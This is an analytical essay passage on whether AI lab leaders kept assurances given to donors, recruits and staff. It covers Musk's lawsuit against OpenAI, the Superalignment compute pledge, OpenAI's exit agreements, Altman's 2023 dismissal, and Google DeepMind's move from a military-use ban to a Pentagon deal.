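In March 2025 Gonzalez Rogers refused to block OpenAI's restructuring while the case went on. She found the emails "highly suggestive" and rejected OpenAI's claim that there was no evidence its leaders had used such commitments to seek Musk's money. But she also pointed to evidence that Musk had considered making OpenAI a for-profit himself, and she called the existence of a trust a "toss-up". She wrote that if a trust existed, preventing a breach would be in the public interest. Joseph Grundfest, a Stanford law professor, took her to mean that "there might well be a charitable trust", according to NBC Bay Area's *Musk loses injunction bid in OpenAI lawsuit but still wins big* (2025).

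By January 2026 the judge had seen Brockman's private notes. After a meeting with Musk in November 2017, he wrote, "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit". He added that if they were running a b-corp (a for-profit company with a public purpose) three months later, "then it was a lie". He also wrote that it would be "wrong to steal the non-profit from him". At a hearing in January, the judge said there was "plenty of evidence" of assurances that OpenAI would keep its nonprofit structure, as Reuters' *Musk lawsuit over OpenAI for-profit conversion can head to trial* (2026) reported. In her ruling, she wrote that the notes could be read to suggest that Brockman intended to deceive Musk.

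More charitably, Brockman understood the difference between a plan and a commitment, and may have been trying to avoid a commitment he might break. But he also expected Musk to say, "correctly", that they hadn't been honest with him about still wanting a for-profit without him. Outside OpenAI, Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, heard about the company's commercial plans in March 2018 and wrote to colleagues, "I wonder if the big OpenAI donors are aware of these plans?"

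At that stage the judge had to read the evidence in Musk's favour and decide only whether a jury should hear it, so none of this was a finding against OpenAI. The notes would have helped most with the fraud claim he later dropped, but that claim had its own weaknesses. It could hardly cover the money he gave before the autumn of 2017. He had also testified that he began to suspect that year that he was "being swindled", which would make it hard to show that he relied on what he was told.

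### Too late

The trial opened in late April 2026 and lasted about three weeks. On May 18, nine jurors took less than two hours to find unanimously that Musk had brought both claims too late. They answered only the first question on the verdict form, according to the Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). The verdict was advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed the claims. She said there was "a substantial amount of evidence to support the jury's finding," according to Goldman's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

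Musk had three years to sue over the trust and two for unjust enrichment, counted from when he knew or should have known of the wrong. He filed in August 2024, so the trust claim was in time only if he neither knew nor should have known before August 2021. He argued that OpenAI had changed gradually and that he understood only in 2023, when Microsoft invested $10 billion. He was right that OpenAI had told him little. Altman told him in March 2019 that the new company would cap investors' profits and that they "should never expect a profit". There was no evidence that Altman also told him about the size of the cap, which was above $250 billion, or about the transfer of nearly all the nonprofit's intellectual property to the new company. But in September 2020 Musk wrote publicly that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft".

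Both sides have overstated the result. William Savitt, OpenAI's lead trial lawyer, called it a substantive decision, but the only substantive finding was about what Musk knew and when. Musk wrote that Altman and Brockman had undoubtedly stolen a charity and that the only question was when, though the jury made no such finding. Musk announced an appeal to the Ninth Circuit, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026), and the appeal appears to be undecided as of early December 2026. Even if he wins, the likely result is another trial, since no jury has considered whether there was a trust.

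The verdict puts donors in an awkward position. Altman's messages in 2018 and 2019 count morally in OpenAI's favour, because they were a partial warning of the kind that Scanlon's principle of loss prevention calls for. But such a warning can also start the time limit for suing, so a donor who waits to see how far the company will go may lose the right to sue before he finds out.

### What recruits were relying on

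In April 2025 twelve former OpenAI employees asked to file a brief supporting Musk's case. *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk's lawsuit* (Goldman, 2025) reported that the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig represented them. The twelve, who included Steven Adler, Jacob Hilton, Daniel Kokotajlo, Gretchen Krueger, Todor Markov and Richard Ngo, had all worked at OpenAI at some point between 2018 and 2024. They described the nonprofit structure as a critical condition of their involvement, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI employees say Sam Altman misled them*, and emphasized OpenAI's Charter.

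OpenAI published the Charter in April 2018, two months after Musk left the board. In it, the company wrote that its primary duty was to humanity and committed to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that came close to building artificial general intelligence first. Ngo had warned Anthropic's critics against treating loose statements of intention as promises. His signature here is consistent with that warning, because the Charter was a formal document and OpenAI had chosen the word "commit".

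Markov went further than the brief's general complaint, calling Altman "a person of low integrity" and the Charter a "smoke screen" for attracting talent, according to Central Florida Lifestyle's *Former OpenAI Employees Back Elon Musk in Legal Battle*. By then he worked for Anthropic, a competitor. OpenAI replied that the nonprofit would keep its oversight role and that the company needed the restructuring to raise money, according to Particle's *Former OpenAI Employees Back Musk's Lawsuit Against For-Profit Transition*. The reply didn't address what managers had told people they were trying to hire.

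Judge Gonzalez Rogers rejected the former employees' brief because it made factual assertions and didn't help with the legal questions before her. A commenter on LessWrong thought she was right, since Musk could have asked the former employees to give evidence directly. TFD's *Ex-OpenAI employee amici leave to file denied* also noted that the Charter may have appeared too late to be part of any agreement with Musk. The Charter would matter far more if a recruit sued.

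### Could a recruit win such a case?

Recruits probably couldn't bring a charitable trust claim, because a trust needs property and they gave labour. Promissory estoppel seems to fit their case better, since the Charter's commitments are clearer than anything Altman wrote to Musk, and taking a job because of them is reliance. But OpenAI didn't promise in the Charter to remain a nonprofit, and it warned that it expected to need substantial resources. A recruit would therefore also have to cite something a manager said, and OpenAI would respond by citing any employment agreement the recruit signed afterward.

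Financial loss would be harder still to show. Someone who turned down a better-paid job in 2018 could claim the difference in salary, but many employees received equity that the move toward profit made extremely valuable. Their main complaint is that they spent years building something they wouldn't have chosen to build. That can count as a wrong under Scanlon's principles, but a court would have trouble translating it into a sum of money.

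Fraud is the better claim for at least one kind of recruit. Suppose Brockman had told an engineer in December 2017 that OpenAI was committed to staying a nonprofit, and she had moved across the country to join. His notes from the month before would be unusually strong evidence that he didn't mean it, far stronger than anything Andrew Lazar had when he sued Rykoff-Sexton. She would still have to prove the conversation and her losses, and her three years to sue would probably have started when the for-profit company was publicly launched in March 2019.

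Someone who joined in 2021 already knew about the for-profit company, so the assurance that mattered to them was that the nonprofit would stay in control of it. It might not be too late to sue over that assurance, but the recruit would have to show that the speaker was already planning to end the nonprofit's control when giving it, and OpenAI would answer that the nonprofit is still in control.

### What the attorneys general obtained

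OpenAI can give that answer largely because of the attorneys general of California, where it operates, and Delaware, where it is incorporated. Both have authority over charitable assets and hold powers that donors and staff lack. When Musk tried to sue Altman and Brockman for self-dealing, for example, Gonzalez Rogers dismissed the claim because California reserves such suits for the attorney general, the charity and its current members, directors and officers, and anyone the attorney general authorises. Less than two weeks after the former employees' brief, an open letter to the two attorneys general opposed the restructuring, with support from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, as Fortune reported.

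In May 2025, after talks with both offices, OpenAI dropped its plan to end the nonprofit's control. That October Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, issued a statement that she did not object to a revised plan, subject to conditions, and California's, Rob Bonta, signed a memorandum of understanding with the company. The for-profit arm became a public benefit corporation, in which the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, holds about a quarter of the shares. The main terms were:

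- The Foundation appoints the corporation's directors and can remove them.
- On safety and security questions, those directors must consider only OpenAI's mission and may not weigh shareholders' financial interests.
- A safety committee of the Foundation can stop the release of a model.
- OpenAI must give notice before it makes significant changes to its governance.

It is much easier to tell when OpenAI has broken one of these terms than what would have contradicted Altman's enthusiasm for "the non-profit structure". If the directors overruled the safety committee to protect the share price, an attorney general could go to court without proving who relied on what, or what anyone privately intended in 2017.

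Donors and recruits gain less because they aren't parties to either document. They can report a violation, but they would depend on an elected official to act on it. The terms also protect only part of what donors and recruits say they were assured. OpenAI can still make profits for investors, and it doesn't have to open-source its technology, which was the other condition Musk says he attached to his gifts.

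## What became of assurances given inside OpenAI and DeepMind?

Insiders at OpenAI and DeepMind had less success than one might expect in holding leaders to their word. They seem better placed to do this than donors, because they see more of what the company does and it needs their work. An OpenAI safety team never got the computing power the company had publicly pledged. OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman and had to take him back within a week. DeepMind's founders secured a ban on military use when they sold to Google, which now supplies AI to the Pentagon. Staff had the most success with OpenAI's exit agreements, which the company abandoned within days of their exposure.

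### A fifth of the computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. In its announcement, *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the company said it would spend "20% of the compute we've secured to date" on the problem over four years. Compute means computing power, mainly from specialised chips. The post also advertised jobs on the team, so anyone who joined had reason to treat the compute as part of the offer.

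The pledge was public and gave a number and a time period, which is more than anyone has produced from Dario Amodei's conversations about the frontier, but it was still ambiguous. One person familiar with the team told Fortune that nobody ever explained how to calculate the 20 percent (Kahn, 2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*). It might have meant 20 percent in each of the four years, 5 percent a year, or 1 or 2 percent a year at first with most of the total in the fourth.

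Suppose a lab has 10,000 chips when it makes this pledge, and the number doubles each year to 20,000, 40,000 and then 80,000. Over the four years, the lab has 150,000 chip-years to use, where a chip-year is one chip running for a year.

| Reading of the pledge | Chips for safety in year one | Four-year total, in chip-years | Share of all the lab's compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of everything the lab comes to have | 2,000 | 30,000 | 20% |
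| 20% of the original chips, every year | 2,000 | 8,000 | 5.3% |
| 5% of the original chips, every year | 500 | 2,000 | 1.3% |
| 1%, 1%, 2% and then 16% of the original chips | 100 | 2,000 | 1.3% |

The most generous reading gives safety work fifteen times as much as the least generous. That most generous reading is hard to reconcile with the words "secured to date", though some people read the pledge that way at the time. Leike himself left those words out when he wrote that "20% of compute is not a small amount", a post quoted in AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023). Under the last schedule in the table, a team could get 1 percent in its first year and have no grounds for complaint until the fourth.

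OpenAI had also pledged the compute to the problem rather than to the team, and wrote that it expected "many teams to contribute", so it could have counted work done elsewhere in the company toward the pledge.

In May 2024 OpenAI disbanded the team, which then had about 25 members. Six people familiar with its work told Kahn that it had never received anything close to 20 percent. OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter, and researchers could ask for extra chips in between, but leaders routinely turned down the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, relayed the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was involved in the decisions.

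Leike had just resigned. In a post quoted in Popular Science's *OpenAI dissolved its team dedicated to preventing rogue AI*, he wrote that he had joined because he thought OpenAI would be the best place in the world for this research, but that he had disagreed with its leaders about priorities for some time. He also wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled for compute. Altman and Greg Brockman thanked him and described an approach to safety that relied more on testing models under development. They didn't say how much compute the team had received, and OpenAI didn't respond to Fortune's questions.

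OpenAI probably broke the pledge in substance, even if nobody outside the company can prove it. If it had meant to catch up later, it would have had little reason to keep refusing the team compute when the team was so far behind, or to close the team. A lawyer could still argue that OpenAI hadn't broken the pledge by May 2024, since more than three years remained and other teams were doing safety work.

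Because OpenAI had published its pledge, nobody had to rely on memory for what it said. But outsiders couldn't check whether OpenAI kept it, because the company's total compute and the team's share were both secret. According to Kahn's sources, Sutskever was the only member of the team with enough influence to win arguments over compute. Five of them said shortages worsened after November 2023, when he stopped working at OpenAI. Another said the problems had existed from the start. If so, even a team led by a co-founder who sat on the board couldn't get the compute OpenAI had publicly pledged.

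### Exit agreements

Kahn's sources spoke anonymously, partly because some feared losing their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement, which forbade them to criticise the company or even acknowledge that the agreement existed. Kelsey Piper reported this for Vox in May 2024, in a passage reproduced in *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. Employees who refused to sign, or who signed and then criticised OpenAI, stood to lose equity that could be worth millions of dollars.

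These agreements made every other assurance at OpenAI harder to enforce, because they silenced the people who had heard it.

The day after Piper's first article, Altman posted that OpenAI had "never clawed back anyone's vested equity" and would not do so if people refused to sign. He said he hadn't known about the provision, should have known, and was embarrassed.

He seems to have been right that OpenAI had never taken anyone's vested equity, since no former employee has publicly reported losing any. But the threat could keep people quiet without OpenAI ever carrying it out. Documents that Piper published the following week showed that in two cases the company gave departing employees seven days to sign. When one asked for more time, a representative warned that not signing could affect their equity.

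The same documents cast doubt on Altman's claim of ignorance. Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* concluded that he did know, because he and other senior executives had signed papers that gave the company this hold over former staff. Altman signed incorporation documents from April 2023 that gave OpenAI broad power over their equity. His signature shows that he was responsible for the terms, but it doesn't prove that he knew about them, because chief executives sign many things they haven't read closely. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, said that his team had noticed the problem about a month before the articles appeared, so at least some senior people knew of it before the public did.

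His post was itself an informal assurance, and former employees had little reason to risk millions of dollars on it. According to the CNBC report quoted in *OpenAI Fallout*, OpenAI then told former staff in a memo that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any Vested Units" and would not enforce the non-disparagement terms. The company also said it would remove those terms from its standard exit papers. It did not release former staff from agreements in which both sides had promised not to criticise each other.

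The memo didn't mention another source of pressure, which was OpenAI's power under the documents to exclude people from sales of its equity. OpenAI isn't publicly traded, so its staff can usually turn equity into cash only when the company arranges a sale. In June 2024, after CNBC reported on this, OpenAI changed its rules to let former employees take part in these sales on the same terms as current ones.

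Outsiders also wanted to know which former employees were still bound by the agreement. Because those who were bound couldn't say so, *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* asked those who were free to say that they were, and recorded the answers in a public spreadsheet. A missing answer would be a clue that someone was still bound.

Former employees succeeded here where the Superalignment team had failed, probably because anyone could read the documents and because nearly every employee had a stake in the outcome, since they would all leave one day. OpenAI also gave up much less by dropping the threat than it would have by handing over a fifth of its chips.

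A few weeks later, Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, wrote that Anthropic had also bound former staff to non-disparagement terms that they couldn't disclose. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied in July 2024 that the company had never tied such terms to vested equity, but had put them in its standard severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. He said Anthropic had started removing the terms in June, that anyone who had signed was free to say so, and that the company wouldn't enforce them against people who raised safety concerns.

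Anthropic's terms were milder, because severance pay is usually an extra that a departing employee can turn down, while vested equity already belongs to them. But McCandlish also said that some agreements had been "unclear" about whether people could disclose them. Neel Nanda, a former employee, answered that his had very explicitly prohibited disclosure. Anthropic corrected the practice but understated how secret the agreements had been.

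### The board that dismissed Altman

In June 2023 Altman told an interviewer that people shouldn't trust any one person with AI. "The board can fire me," he said. "I think that's important." The board fired him on November 17, and he had his job back by November 22.

His statement was legally accurate, because the nonprofit's directors controlled the company and investors had no vote. Four of the six directors, including Sutskever and Helen Toner, voted to remove Altman. They announced that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board" but gave no examples.

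Toner gave examples on a podcast in May 2024. She said the directors learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, that Altman hadn't told them he owned OpenAI's startup fund, and that on several occasions he gave them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. She also said he lied to other directors to try to get her off the board after she co-wrote the paper that compared OpenAI unfavourably with Anthropic.

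Sutskever gave his account under oath in October 2025, in a deposition for Elon Musk's lawsuit. Before the dismissal, he had sent the independent directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of turning executives against one another. Much of it came from Murati, and he admitted that he hadn't checked some of it with the other people involved, because he believed her. In one of Murati's examples, described in 2025 by Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, Altman told her that OpenAI's legal department saw no need for the company's safety board to review the GPT-4 Turbo model. She asked OpenAI's top lawyer, who said he hadn't told Altman that.

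Most of these complaints concern what Altman said about facts rather than plans, so he can't answer them by saying that he expressed an intention and made no commitment. A chief executive owes directors accurate answers whether or not he has promised to give them. If Murati's account is right, Altman misstated what the lawyers had said, and no later change of circumstances could excuse that.

Altman and his allies answered some of the charges. OpenAI said he had no financial interest in the startup fund. Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined the board after the crisis, pointed out that ChatGPT ran on a model that had been available for months, so its launch hadn't seemed important beforehand. Altman conceded he should have handled his dispute with Toner "with more grace and care".

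The new board also hired the law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed more than 30,000 documents and interviewed the former directors. OpenAI published a summary of the firm's findings in March 2024, but not a full report. According to the summary, the old board acted within its discretion when it dismissed Altman after a breakdown of trust, and concerns about product safety or finances did not prompt the dismissal. WilmerHale concluded that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". This leaves open whether the directors had good reason to dismiss him, and a breakdown of trust is what one would expect if he had misled them.

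The dismissal failed because the board did not control the people and money that OpenAI depended on. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to the company, offered to hire Altman and anyone who followed him. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors resigned and reinstated him. Many also stood to make money from a planned sale of employee shares, which the crisis had put at risk.

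The directors could have made their case to the staff but kept most of the evidence to themselves, so employees had to choose between a leader they knew and a one-sentence accusation. Even Murati, who had supplied much of the evidence, signed the letter. Sutskever also signed it and wrote that he "deeply regretted" his part in the dismissal. He and Toner then left the board.

### DeepMind's agreements with Google

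Unlike Musk and the Superalignment team, DeepMind's founders had a signed contract. DeepMind and Google signed the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement before Google bought the company in 2014, according to 9to5Google's summary of an account in The Economist's *1843* magazine. The agreement was meant to stop Google from unilaterally taking control of DeepMind's technology, and an ethics board would control any artificial general intelligence that DeepMind built. Nobody has published the contract, and the board's membership was secret.

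Parmy Olson, a journalist who has covered DeepMind for years, describes an ethics board that met only once, in 2015. DeepMind's founders then looked for a stronger structure. In 2017 they told staff at a retreat in Scotland that they planned to separate from Google. One idea was to adopt a legal form like a nonprofit's, because they thought no single corporation should control powerful AI. Talks with Google lasted for years, until Google refused. DeepMind told its staff in April 2021 that the talks were over.

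The plan that staff heard in Scotland depended on Google's consent, so the founders broke no promise when Google withheld it. They still had a duty to promptly tell anyone who had joined or stayed because of the plan when it began to fail.

Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, later came to doubt that formal structures would have helped. He told Sebastian Mallaby, who wrote *The Infinity Machine*, that even a governance board would probably fail to "do the right thing" in a crisis. He thought it better to earn Google's trust and be part of the discussion when safety questions came up. OpenAI's board crisis gives his view some support, since formal authority failed there within days. But his alternative depends on him staying involved, on Google listening to him, and on his goals remaining what they were in 2014.

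### From a military ban to the Pentagon

Hassabis has said that under the 2014 purchase agreement, "no technology coming out of DeepMind will be used for military or intelligence purposes." Alex Turner, a research scientist who left the company in June 2026, quotes him in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*. In 2018, Google published AI principles that ruled out weapons designed to injure people and surveillance that violated international norms. The same year, DeepMind and several of its leaders, including Hassabis, signed a public pledge to "neither participate in nor support" the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. Jeff Dean, now Google's chief scientist, also signed.

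In February 2025 Google removed the bans on weapons and surveillance from its principles, and Hassabis co-wrote the announcement. In April 2026 news outlets reported that Google had signed a classified agreement allowing the Pentagon to use its AI for "any lawful government purpose". The parties agreed that the system "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. But the agreement gave Google no right to veto lawful operations, according to reporting quoted in Turner's longer essay, *Why I left Google DeepMind*.

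After the 2025 change, an interviewer asked Hassabis whether he had compromised on the ban. He said no. He said that the world had become much more dangerous and companies needed to work with governments, but that "nothing's changed about our principles", which had always been to weigh benefits against harms. Turner rightly objects that Hassabis had himself announced the removal of the bans. Hassabis could not consistently argue both that Google had changed its rules for good reason and that it hadn't changed them.

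The argument that the world has become more dangerous is the better one. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 was the kind of later event that passes Hobbes's test. It can justify revising Google's principles, which were a policy, and Google at least revised them in public. It does less to justify abandoning the 2014 ban, if that was a binding term of the sale. But by 2025 Google owned DeepMind, and the founder best placed to object was defending the change. A contract offers little protection when the people who can enforce it no longer want to. DeepMind's employees might have wanted to enforce the ban, but they weren't parties to the contract.

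The autonomous weapons pledge is different, because Google couldn't revise it on the signers' behalf. The signers wrote that they were holding themselves to it because there were no international rules against such weapons. There still are none, so the pledge still applies by its own terms. Whether anyone has broken it depends on what counts as support. Turner argues that a signer supports autonomous weapons by building AI for a military that wants them, after the company has given up its right to restrict their use. One could reply that failing to prohibit something isn't the same as supporting it, and there is no public evidence that Google's models control such a weapon. In February 2026, Google also withdrew from a Pentagon drone-swarm contest after an ethics review, as Turner acknowledges.

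Turner's reading seems too strict for an ordinary researcher at Google but reasonable for Hassabis and Dean, who had influence over what the company sold. Turner thinks a signer who stays should publicly explain how staying fits the pledge, or say that they no longer stand by it.

Turner also writes that in March 2026 senior managers repeatedly assured him that Google's leaders cared about these issues and wouldn't sign an agreement allowing all lawful uses. He can't prove those conversations took place, and he tells readers to weigh his account accordingly. If it is accurate, the managers were predicting what other people would do, so they could have been wrong without lying or breaking a promise. Turner didn't rely on their assurances. He circulated a memo explaining why Google would probably give in, and took vacation days to draft 25 pages of contract terms and oversight rules. Hassabis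 referred the draft to two senior policy staff, who passed Turner on to their juniors and never gave him an assessment.

Google dropped a military contract after its employees protested in 2018, and in 2026 some Pentagon officials still worried that it might back out again. This time about 250 people signed a petition asking Dean to stop any deal that crossed basic red lines, and more than 600 signed a letter asking Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse classified work. Dean signed a court brief supporting Anthropic, which the government had labelled a supply chain risk for refusing similar terms. That punishment gave Google a reason to fear the Pentagon more than its own staff. Few employees threatened to quit if Google signed a deal, and Turner knew of only one other person who quit over it, a director in Android security.
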